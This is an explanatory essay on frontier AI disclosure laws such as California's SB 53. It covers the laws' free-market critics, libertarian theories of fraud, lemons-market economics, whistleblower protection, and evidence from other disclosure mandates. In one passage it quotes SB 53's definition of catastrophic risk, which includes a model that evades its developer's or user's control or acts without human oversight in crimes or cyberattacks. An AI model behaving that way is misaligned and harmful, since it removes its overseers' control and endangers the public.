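# Disclosure laws for frontier AI and their free-market critics

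## Background: two California bills and their critics

A disclosure law for frontier AI requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. It sets no safety standard and does not require companies to get permission before releasing a product. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

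Some advocates of disclosure laws argue that people who oppose most AI regulation on free-market grounds can accept a duty to disclose, because it resembles the law against fraud. California offers an unusually good test of that claim because the same state senator introduced two frontier AI bills a year apart, and the second relied on disclosure far more than the first.

### Frontier models, safety policies and catastrophic risk

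A foundation model is an AI system trained on a broad body of data that can be adapted to many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples from early 2025, though newer models have long since overtaken all three. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, both California bills used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

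Most leading developers had safety policies before any law required them. A typical policy describes how the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and sets thresholds for adding safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for instance, called for stricter protections once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025 the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

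Developers wrote such documents partly because they had promised governments, including the White House, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and partly because a published policy gives outsiders something to hold them to. Competition, however, gives them a reason to do less. According to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic told California legislators that, without a legal duty, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

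SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 used a related term, "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from the same kinds of weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from largely autonomous criminal conduct (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). It also had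 a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, which SB 53 lacks.

Neither definition covers biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs. A critic's view of these two bills is therefore weak evidence of their view of AI regulation in general.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models, take reasonable care against critical harm and hire outside auditors. Wiener said it would write into law the testing that companies had already agreed to do. According to CalMatters, a California news organisation, the legislature passed the bill in late August 2024 over the objections of Google, Meta, OpenAI and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it.

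Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring where people use a system and whether the use is risky, and he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where the technology was heading. These are not free-market arguments. The first implies that the bill covered too little, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The size threshold cannot have been decisive either, because he signed SB 53, which kept the same 10^26 line.

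Newsom then asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report, the one by Bommasani and colleagues, on 17 June 2025. In it, the group took no side on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that policy should draw on developers' expertise, since they know most about their own models, while giving outsiders the means to check their claims. The group recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, evaluation by third parties and a system for reporting incidents. It drew partly on the history of the tobacco industry, where companies' suppression of independent research had limited consumers' choices and led to expensive litigation.

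The group also had a reason for disclosure unrelated to free-market thinking. Policymakers risk entrenching useless rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof, and disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a GovAI report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, likewise explains SB 53 as a means of informing future policies. This rationale gives some support to critics who fear that disclosure is the first step towards heavier regulation.

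SB 53 was largely a whistleblower bill when Wiener announced it in February 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and it also included a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it in May without a no vote, but the bill did not yet contain disclosure duties, so the vote does not show support for them. Wiener added them by amendment on 8 July, after the working group had reported, and announced the change the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Further amendments in early September narrowed the bill and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which weakened the "verify" half of the motto. The legislature approved the final bill on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. In the Office of the Governor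 of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's leaders wrote that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

### Four groups of critics

Press accounts of these fights tend to use "the industry" or "opponents of regulation" for at least four groups with different motives.

Libertarian and market-oriented think tanks argue from principle. People from ALEC Action, the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those who signed *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (Nelson, Kolas and colleagues, 2024). They objected to the precautionary principle, to liability for other people's misuse of a model and to the likely effect on open-source AI, whose developers release their models for anyone to use and modify. The R Street Institute has the text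 on its website as *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. ALEC Action called its alternative "principled, free-market AI policy" and allowed for narrow rules on concrete harms where absolutely necessary.

Independent writers with the same outlook can change their minds without consulting a board or members. The best known is Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 and later advised the White House on AI.

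**Industry trade groups and investors** speak for firms with money at stake. They include the Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. This group also includes AI developers speaking for themselves, even those that favour regulation.

**Republican legislators** cast votes, often without giving reasons.

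The groups overlap in public, which helps explain the confusion. In August 2024 two think tanks, R Street and TechFreedom, joined several business groups in asking Newsom for a veto. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), described the signatories as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". One of the business groups, Chamber of Progress, nonetheless announced it as a "tech industry letter" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Praise for SB 53 has been grouped in the same way. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) named three opponents of SB 1047 who spoke well of SB 53: the policy writer Ball, the investor Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks. Of the three, only Ball's view bears directly on what free-market writers think.

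A trade group's position is poor evidence of free-market opinion because it follows its members' interests, which may favour regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, accepted "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI" in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter asking for a veto. A year later the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that SB 53 left out small developers whose models might be dangerous. Few libertarians would ask the state to regulate more companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, worried instead that the law might force startups out of the market, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

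Votes on SB 53 do not clearly show what legislators thought of disclosure. They voted on the whole bill, which also contained the plan for a public computing cluster, and a free-market Republican could dislike that plan while having no objection to disclosure. Party loyalty also matters, since only Democrats sponsored the bill. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and a state legislator who agreed with them might reject any California law on the subject. A vote in favor might likewise reflect worry about AI, a wish to restrain large technology companies, or indifference.

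A think tank's endorsement would therefore not predict Republican votes, nor would those votes show that libertarian scholars had changed their minds. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 belonged to none of the four groups. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that she firmly supported AI governance but thought the science of AI safety was too immature for this bill.

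### A scale of acceptance

"Support", like "opponents", can cover several different positions. The scale below lists five, from most to least favourable, with examples from the debate over SB 53.

| Position | What the person or body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement before passage | Asks lawmakers to adopt the bill while they can still reject it | Anthropic's letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed |
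| Approval after passage | Welcomes the law once the outcome is settled | Meta called it "a positive step", as Lima-Strong reports |
| Preference over a stricter bill | Calls the bill better than an alternative, without asking for its adoption | Ball, Casado and Brooks, on Tran's description |
| Silence | Takes no public position | See below |
| Opposition | Asks lawmakers to reject the bill, or to amend it first | Chamber of Progress; TechNet, unless amended |

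The order of events matters most for the top two rows. Endorsing a bill is risky because it may help to pass a law that binds the endorser or annoys its allies. Approving of the law once it has been signed is much less risky. Tran reports that OpenAI and Meta both lobbied against SB 53 and spoke well of it after Newsom signed it. A company can therefore move from opposition to approval without ever having wanted the law.

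The Assembly committee's September 2025 list of registered supporters and opponents of SB 53 does not include R Street, ALEC Action, the Competitive Enterprise Institute or the Abundance Institute, although people from all four had signed the letter against SB 1047. Their absence is hard to interpret. They may have found SB 53 tolerable, but they may equally have been busy with the fight in Congress or have thought the bill certain to pass. Critics can also take a position without registering it, for example by publishing an essay.

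Legislators' votes are separate from the scale. An aye vote helps a bill become law whatever the legislator thinks of it. A member who does not vote gives no such help, because a California bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting.

### The claim in two forms

The strong claim is that disclosure laws win free-market support. Confirming it would require evidence that think tanks or writers who oppose AI regulation on principle endorsed a disclosure-only law before it passed, or that legislators with the same view voted for one. An AI company's approval would not be enough, nor would a libertarian's remark that SB 53 improves on SB 1047.

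The weak form of the claim is that disclosure reduces free-market opposition. Critics preferring a disclosure bill, critics staying silent, and a fall in no votes would all count as support. This form is easier to satisfy but harder to test, because almost any milder bill will draw less opposition than a harsher one. SB 53 was milder in several ways. It capped penalties at $1 million per violation and placed its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also followed a report that the governor had commissioned. AI had advanced in the intervening year, and part of the debate had moved to Washington. To credit disclosure with the change, one would need evidence that critics gave it as their reason, or that disclosure bills in other states met a similar response.

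## The argument that disclosure is a rule against fraud

Nearly all free-market thinkers want the state to stop fraud, and advocates of disclosure laws build on that agreement. They argue that if a company may not lie about the dangers of its product, requiring it to state what it knows about them is a small further step, and that the company stays free to build and sell what it likes.

The link to fraud is most explicit in a federal bill that Dean Ball drafted after leaving the White House. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any company that spends $1 billion on AI research and development within three years to publish a safety and security framework, much like SB 53's frontier AI framework. Failure to publish would count as an "unfair or deceptive" practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer-protection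 statute. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that detailed government rules on reducing risk would probably cause more problems than they solved. He would instead have developers manage the risks themselves and tell the public how they do it.

Burtell and Mahmood (2026) recommend safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection in *AI Transparency*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Their argument is more about how people could use the information than about preventing fraud. They argue that customers could compare products and switch, and that courts could compare a defendant's precautions with those its competitors had published.

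### The exception for fraud

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) argued that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits while competing openly, "without deception or fraud". He compared government to an umpire who enforces the rules of a game. Those rules included honoring contracts, and he considered fraud a breach of contract.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick limited his minimal state to a few tasks, such as enforcing contracts and protecting people against force, theft and fraud. Jan Narveson, another libertarian, went further and held that restraints on force and fraud are the market itself. *Can Libertarians Get Away with Fraud?* (Ferguson, 2018) cites both as examples of a position that virtually all libertarians share.

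Libertarians usually justify this exception by treating fraud as a form of theft. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the economist Murray Rothbard describes a man who pays gold for chinaware and receives an empty crate. The buyer agreed to part with the gold only in exchange for chinaware, so the seller holds it without the buyer's consent. A 2009 piece on Econlib, a libertarian-leaning economics website, makes the same argument about a buyer who pays for a projector and gets a box of straw.

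This account also limits what counts as fraud. In Mises Wire's *The Problem with "Fraud"*, the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella imagines a seller who knowingly passes off rotten apples as fit to eat. The sale is theft because the buyer's payment depended on the apples being sound. Someone who falsely claims on a website to have written a famous novel is lying but takes nobody's property, so Kinsella sees no violation of rights. On this theory, a developer commits fraud if it sells access to a model by citing safety tests that it knows it never ran. A false statement that has no bearing on any sale is harder to count as fraud.

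The exception for fraud is more disputed in philosophy than in politics. Child (1994), in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?*, argued that libertarians cannot derive it from their own principles. Libertarians hold that people own themselves and their property, and that only force, threats of force or theft by stealth violate those rights, and lying is none of these. They also deny any general duty to help other people, which leaves buyers responsible for checking what they buy. Child concluded that consistent libertarians must accept *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", in a form that permits outright lies.

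Ferguson agrees that deceit violates no basic libertarian right, but thinks libertarians can still call a deceitful exchange invalid if they borrow a moral theory from outside libertarianism. He adds that a buyer cannot solve the problem by contracting for the truth, because the seller could lie about that contract too, and the buyer would need another contract to guard against the second lie.

This dispute matters little to a legislator counting likely opponents, because Child himself had not found a libertarian willing to tolerate fraud. But the dispute shows that the exception rests on a widely shared judgement about lying, and people who share that judgement may still reject a duty to disclose.

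### Two duties

Child's definitions of fraud help to separate a ban on false statements from a duty to make statements. His weak standard forbids sellers from explicitly misrepresenting a material fact. His strong standard also forbids them from making false suggestions, or from omitting a material fact with intent to deceive.

A developer that announces it tests whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, and then skips the tests, breaches both standards if the tests matter to buyers. A developer that advertises a model as safe while hiding a test the model failed may breach only the strong one. A developer that publishes no policy and makes no safety claims breaches neither, unless it stays silent to deceive. A disclosure law affects this last developer most, because it must now write and publish something.

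Many libertarians think rights only require people to leave one another alone. A duty to publish would require a company to act even if it were honest and had wronged no one. Ball's bill gets around this objection by defining a developer's failure to publish as deception under the law, without showing that silence deceives anyone.

John Stuart Mill offers better support for a duty to speak. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he considered the sale of poisons, which have both lawful and criminal uses. He thought the state could require a label warning of the danger, since "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the substance is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make the poison expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate purposes. His position is close to the modern preference for disclosure over licensing,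 and it does not depend on any seller having lied.

Mill would also have let the state require sellers to keep a register of each sale, with the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, to help detect a crime afterwards. The register is a closer precedent for SB 53's incident reports than the label is, because the reports go to the government and are meant to protect people who may never have bought the product. But Mill was wary of such powers, because he thought a government could abuse its power to prevent crime far more easily than its power to punish it.

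Poison labels are also short and state an undisputed fact, whereas a frontier AI framework sets out a company's judgement about uncertain risks, often at length. That difference matters when courts decide how much speech a government may compel.

### The market for lemons

Economists have a separate argument for disclosure, based on information asymmetry, that applies even when no seller lies. Information asymmetry means that one side of a sale knows more about the product than the other. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this gap can drive good products off the market. His example was used cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The seller knows things about the car that a buyer could discover only at great cost, if at all, as MacKie-Mason (2008) explains in *Hidden Characteristics I*, a set of lecture notes on the model.

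The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose half the models on sale are safe and half unsafe. A safe model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 80 to provide. An unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers know these figures but cannot tell which models are safe.

A buyer choosing at random would pay at most the average value:

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70

That is less than the 80 a safe model costs, so sellers of safe models withdraw. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain and offer no more than 40. Unsafe models still sell, since they cost 30. The market loses the gain of 20 that each safe sale would have created for the buyer and seller to share.

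The outcome depends on the share of models that are safe. If at least two thirds were safe, the average value would reach 80 and safe models could stay on the market. Information asymmetry alone therefore does not justify a disclosure law; someone must also show that the problem is large enough to matter.

Fraud law solves only part of this problem. Without it, every seller of an unsafe model could call the model safe, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim. But the market in the example fails while all the sellers stay silent, so there is no false statement to punish. Advocates who move from "fraud is wrong" to "buyers lack information" are making a different argument, even if they use both to support the same bill.

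### Why sellers might disclose without a law

A free-market critic can accept Akerlof's model and still reject a mandate. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that sellers may reveal what they know even when no law requires it. In the example above, a seller who can prove that a model is safe can charge up to 100 for it. Buyers will assume that a seller who offers no proof has an unsafe model, and will pay no more than 40.

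When there are more than two levels of quality, disclosure spreads from the best sellers down. If equal numbers of models are worth 100, 70 and 40, the average is 70, so sellers of the best models prove their quality to get a higher price. The average among the rest is then 55, so sellers of models worth 70 have a reason to do the same. Only sellers of the worst models gain nothing by disclosing, and buyers correctly infer that a model is worth 40 if its seller discloses nothing.

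The result holds only if sellers know the quality of what they sell and can prove it cheaply, and if buyers understand the proof and treat silence as a sign of poor quality. The law still matters under these conditions because penalties for lying help make sellers' statements believable, but a ban on false statements is enough, without a duty to disclose.

Some evidence fits this account. Most leading AI developers published safety policies voluntarily. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy, that thorough documentation gives companies a competitive advantage and reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. If so, those developers have good reason to publish even if no law requires it.

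Safety claims about frontier models, however, fit most of these conditions poorly. Developers do not always know how dangerous their own models are. One example is Claude Opus 4, whose precautionary safeguards Bommasani and colleagues describe. Safety claims are also hard to prove, because a developer cannot publish every test for help with biological weapons without providing some of that help, and outsiders without access to a model may be unable to repeat the tests. Finally, buyers lack a common scale for comparing companies' policies.

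In the two-quality example, a seller of safe models gains at most 20 from each sale, so it will also stay silent if proving safety costs more than that. Having to reveal trade secrets, or evidence that a plaintiff could later use in court, may deter it as well.

Private testing could fill some of the gap. Friedman pointed to consumer testing organisations and to department stores that vouch for what they stock. But he noted that a tester who sells a report to one customer cannot easily stop that customer from passing it on, and so may never earn enough to cover the cost of testing. He counted this as a possible reason for government certification, which would still let uncertified sellers trade.

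A duty to disclose fixes only some of these failures. It can standardize information and stop a company from withholding bad results. But a developer cannot report a danger that nobody has discovered, so the law would also have to require testing. Without some outside check, readers would still have to trust what the company writes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives a related warning, drawn from work by Guha and colleagues, that disclosure rules for AI may be cheap and easy to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on.

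### Harm to people outside the sale

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and most victims of a catastrophe would have no part in the sale. Suppose each sale of an unsafe model also causes an expected harm of 25 to outsiders. A fully informed buyer still values the model at 40, and the seller can still provide it for 30. They can agree on a price of 35 and each gain 5, but society has a net loss of 15.

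The table gives the results for one safe and one unsafe model. The last two rows assume that courts make the seller of an unsafe model pay for the harm to outsiders, which raises the model's cost from 30 to 55.

| Rules of the market | Models sold | Gain to buyers and sellers | Harm to outsiders | Net result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buyers cannot tell the models apart | Unsafe only | 10 | 25 | −15 |
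| Buyers can tell them apart | Both | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Buyers cannot tell; seller pays for harm | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers can tell; seller pays for harm | Safe only | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The best result here requires both information and liability. Information helps by bringing the safe model back to the market, but it does not stop the unsafe sale. Liability stops the unsafe sale, but without information the safe model still goes unsold, because buyers will pay no more than 70 for a model they cannot identify.

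The example treats models like used cars, each of which goes to one buyer. But the same software can be sold to many buyers, so informed buyers might all choose the safe model. If sellers charged only their costs, buyers in this example would choose it, because they would gain 20 from a safe model and 10 from an unsafe one. But if skipping safety work cut the cost of the unsafe model to 15, buyers would gain 25 from it and choose it regardless of the harm to outsiders.

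Fraud law can also miss lies about danger to strangers. Ferguson notes that a lie counts as fraud only if it concerns a material fact, one that made a difference to the deal. If buyers care only about their own risk, a false statement about danger to others may make no difference to them. SB 53 has its own clause on false statements, so it doesn't depend on a customer having been cheated.

Friedman treated harm to outsiders separately, as "neighborhood effects". In his example, an incompetent doctor who harms only his patient is a matter between the two of them. But if bad treatment starts an epidemic, it harms third parties, and Friedman thought it conceivable that everyone, including the doctor and the patient, would accept a rule restricting medicine to competent people. For those who worried only about patients' ignorance, he wrote that "all that is needed is to make the relevant information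 available".

Advocates of disclosure can appeal to the ignorance of customers, which by Friedman's reasoning favours information over licensing, but this argument leaves out the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. The danger to everyone else is a stronger reason for government to act, but it may justify more than disclosure. Friedman did not think such danger justified licensing even in medicine. He warned that people had used neighborhood effects to defend almost every conceivable intervention, and he wanted the threat to freedom counted against each one.

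Other free-market thinkers would leave harm to outsiders to the courts. Rothbard regarded factory smoke as an invasion of other people's property, and wanted its victims to sue instead of relying on rules from a government bureau. Ball likewise relies on the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, to compensate people harmed by AI. Burtell and Mahmood explain that disclosure of companies' precautions could help an injured person show that a defendant did less than the rest of the industry. On this view, lawyers and judges would be the main users of a safety policy, and customers would not need to read it.

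Lawsuits work less well for the largest harms, because a developer that would go bankrupt before paying all the damages does not face the full cost of the risk it takes. SB 53's heavier duties can apply to a company whose annual revenue is only about half the property damage that the law counts as catastrophic. In the example, if bankruptcy limited the seller's expected payment to 8, the unsafe model would cost 38 and still sell for up to 40. Some free-market critics also oppose liability, including the think-tank signatories of the 2024 letter against SB 1047.

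### Whistleblowers and freedom of contract

Employees may know about a danger long before customers or regulators do. A developer can try to keep them quiet by making silence a condition of a job or of severance pay. From a free-market standpoint, the drawback of a law that lets them speak anyway is that it overrides an agreement both sides made willingly, perhaps with higher pay in exchange for the employee's silence.

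Rothbard defended even blackmail on the grounds of freedom of contract. He reasoned that a blackmailer sells the service of not publishing certain information and threatens no violence. By that logic, a company may certainly pay an employee to stay silent.

But his theory of contract makes such a bargain hard to enforce. Rothbard thought courts should protect property and should not enforce promises as such. If an actor agrees to make three films and walks away before the studio has paid, the actor has stolen nothing and owes no damages, even if the contract provided for them. An employee who breaks a promise of silence seems to be in much the same position. A court might order the employee to return money the company paid for silence, but could not compel the silence itself. A law refusing to enforce these agreements would therefore remove few legal powers that Rothbard would have given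 employers.

Protection against retaliation is harder for him to accept. He allowed the film studio to refuse to hire the actor again and to warn other studios, since nobody has a right to make others do business with them. A company that dismisses an employee for talking is likewise refusing to do business with that person. A strict defender of free contract therefore has a principled reason to object to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

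The usual reply is that the contract can harm people who never agreed to it. Mill observed that the law does not hold people to "engagements which violate the rights of third parties". An agreement to hide a fraud is such an engagement, because it helps the seller take customers' money on false terms. Anyone who accepts the exception for fraud therefore has reason to protect an employee who exposes it.

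The fraud argument is harder to apply if a developer hides a serious risk but never told anyone that its model was safe. Supporters of disclosure laws then have to argue that concealment exposes strangers to a harm they have not accepted. Someone who regards pollution as an invasion of property, as Rothbard did, could extend that idea to the reckless release of a dangerous model. But employees can be wrong about a risk, and some of what they know is a legitimate trade secret. A rule that protects reports to a public authority meets these concerns better than one that protects any disclosure to anyone.

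Proposals differ in how far they go. *Radical Optionality*, a report by Winter and Bullock, recommends protecting employees at frontier AI companies who report risks to public safety or national security, which covers much more than fraud. Burtell and Mahmood would protect reports to bodies such as the Justice Department, and they suggest whistleblowers could receive a share of any penalty, as they can in securities cases. The state would then be paying for information that a company had already paid to keep private, which departs further from freedom of contract than declining to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

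### Is disclosure the minimal rule?

A disclosure law is not minimal if "minimal" means the least government possible, because the state could pass no new law or even enforce less of the law it has. Jeffrey Miron, writing as a vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that enforcing contracts and relying on people's caution would limit fraud better than making it a crime. He contrasted shareholders, who know that a chief executive might embezzle, and used-car buyers, who know about lemons, with a burgled homeowner, who has had no earlier dealings with the burglar and has no easy way to avoid the loss.

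Miron's own distinction weakens his case for leaving people to protect themselves when the danger is catastrophic. That case is strongest for a developer's customers, but someone killed in an attack that an AI model made possible may never have heard of the developer, and so resembles the homeowner more than the car buyer.

Free-market critics more commonly argue that government should enforce the laws it already has. Winter and Bullock attribute this view to the writer Adam Thierer, who also wants officials to help the industry regulate itself. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sympathetic to markets, took a related position in comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It urged Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train AI models, but to keep general consumer-protection law and the powers of the Federal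 Trade Commission (FTC).

ICLE's comments to the FTC on AI suppression explain that, to prove deception under existing law, the agency must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Breaking a prominent safety promise to customers could well meet that test. A case against a company that has promised nothing would be much harder to make, and ICLE wants the agency to be cautious about inferring what consumers expect from such a new product. Companies also protect themselves with warnings. ICLE quotes the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, all of which include a warning that the output may be wrong.

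Enforcing fraud law without requiring disclosure can encourage developers to stay silent. Regulators and plaintiffs can hold a developer to the promises in a detailed safety policy it publishes, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids that risk. A duty to publish removes this advantage. This is the best reason to treat disclosure as a complement to fraud law, though companies may respond by promising as little as the statute allows.

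So disclosure is easier to defend as minimal in a narrower sense, as the lightest rule that would give the public information companies prefer to withhold. How light it is depends on what they must disclose. Publishing an existing document takes little work, but Ball's bill would require a policy with capability thresholds, testing methods and criteria for halting training or release. A company without such a policy would have to create one, and would then face pressure to follow it. Although the bill would not set a level of safety, it would influence how a company manages risk.

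Friedman would also have been suspicious because he thought that even a simple register of people in a trade tended to lead to certification and then to licences, as established members pressed for each step to keep newcomers out. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". A critic of Friedman's school would take that phrase to mean that large companies were imposing their own practices on competitors. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which weakens the objection by sparing most newcomers, but a later legislature could lower the threshold.

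Friedman accepted that some trades might be so prone to fraud that the state should register their members in advance. He gave taxi drivers as a possible example, since a numbered cab lets a robbed passenger identify the driver. He thought each rule should be judged by a "balance sheet" of its advantages and disadvantages. The libertarian Reason Foundation applies much the same test in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information it produces.

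## What disclosure laws have done in other markets, and what courts allow

Economists have studied the costs and benefits of older disclosure laws since the 1960s. These laws have worked well in some markets and poorly in others, so supporters and opponents of mandates can each find studies to cite.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success story is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants a card for their window showing an A, B or C, based on their latest health inspection. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but diners rarely saw the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) used the change to study what happens when customers can see a score that already exists.

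Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Revenue grew by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie calculated that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

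Opponents of mandates can cite the same study. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card and others let owners choose, but scores rose in both groups of cities. That fits the theory that customers treat nondisclosure as a bad sign.

The health result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked it with more hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were already unusually high. They found the same "effect" in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. Their criticism does not affect the revenue figures. But higher scores do not prove that kitchens are cleaner if inspectors become more generous once a grade affects a restaurant's income.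 In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho had already found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which left diners with little to compare.

### Company accounts

Federal securities law more closely resembles SB 53. Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company may sell risky shares as long as it tells investors the truth about them, usually in long documents. Free-market economists soon asked whether these laws had benefited investors.

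In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the Chicago economist George Stigler compared new industrial shares sold in 1923–1928, before the disclosure laws, with those sold in 1949–1955, and followed their prices against the wider market for up to five years. In both periods, new shares trailed the market by about a fifth on average after one year. Buyers should have done better in the later period if disclosure had kept bad shares away from the public. Results varied less from share to share in the later period, which Stigler attributed to regulators keeping risky young companies off the market. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year, in *The S.E.C. Through a Glass Darkly*, that his data contained errors and that, once these were corrected, buyers had done better in the later period. The two periods were also about two decades apart and differed in much besides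 securities law.

George Benston (1973) avoided that problem in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* by comparing companies at the same moment. About 62 percent of the New York Stock Exchange companies in his sample published their sales before the 1934 Act required it. The Act should have mattered most to the other 38 percent, but he found no sign that it changed how their shares performed. His test was narrow. Most companies that kept their sales secret already published other accounts, and the Act covered every company on the exchange, so he had no unaffected group for comparison.

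In 1964 Congress extended the duties of listed companies to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the companies that faced the most new duties with listed companies that faced none. Between the proposal of the law and its entry into force, shares in the affected companies outperformed those in the listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 percent. They also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Investors evidently valued the new rules. But the figures do not measure the benefit to society, because the economists could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

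These findings are compatible with Benston's. He studied companies that already published most of what the law required, while many over-the-counter companies had published little. A mandate seems to matter most when it reveals information the market lacked. By that reasoning, SB 53 will have the least effect on developers that already had safety policies, though it does make those policies harder to withdraw. Benston's method would miss that benefit.

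### Mine safety and pollution

Investors and diners use disclosures to protect themselves. SB 53 is mainly about protecting other people, and fewer studies deal with that case.

Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required public companies that own mines to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the mine-safety regulator already posted those records online. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners did not report to the securities regulator. They found that safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. Showing investors information that was already public was apparently enough to change how managers ran the mines.

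The evidence on pollution is similar. In November 2026 a federal appeals court accepted studies finding that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 7 to 8 percent after they were required to report them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

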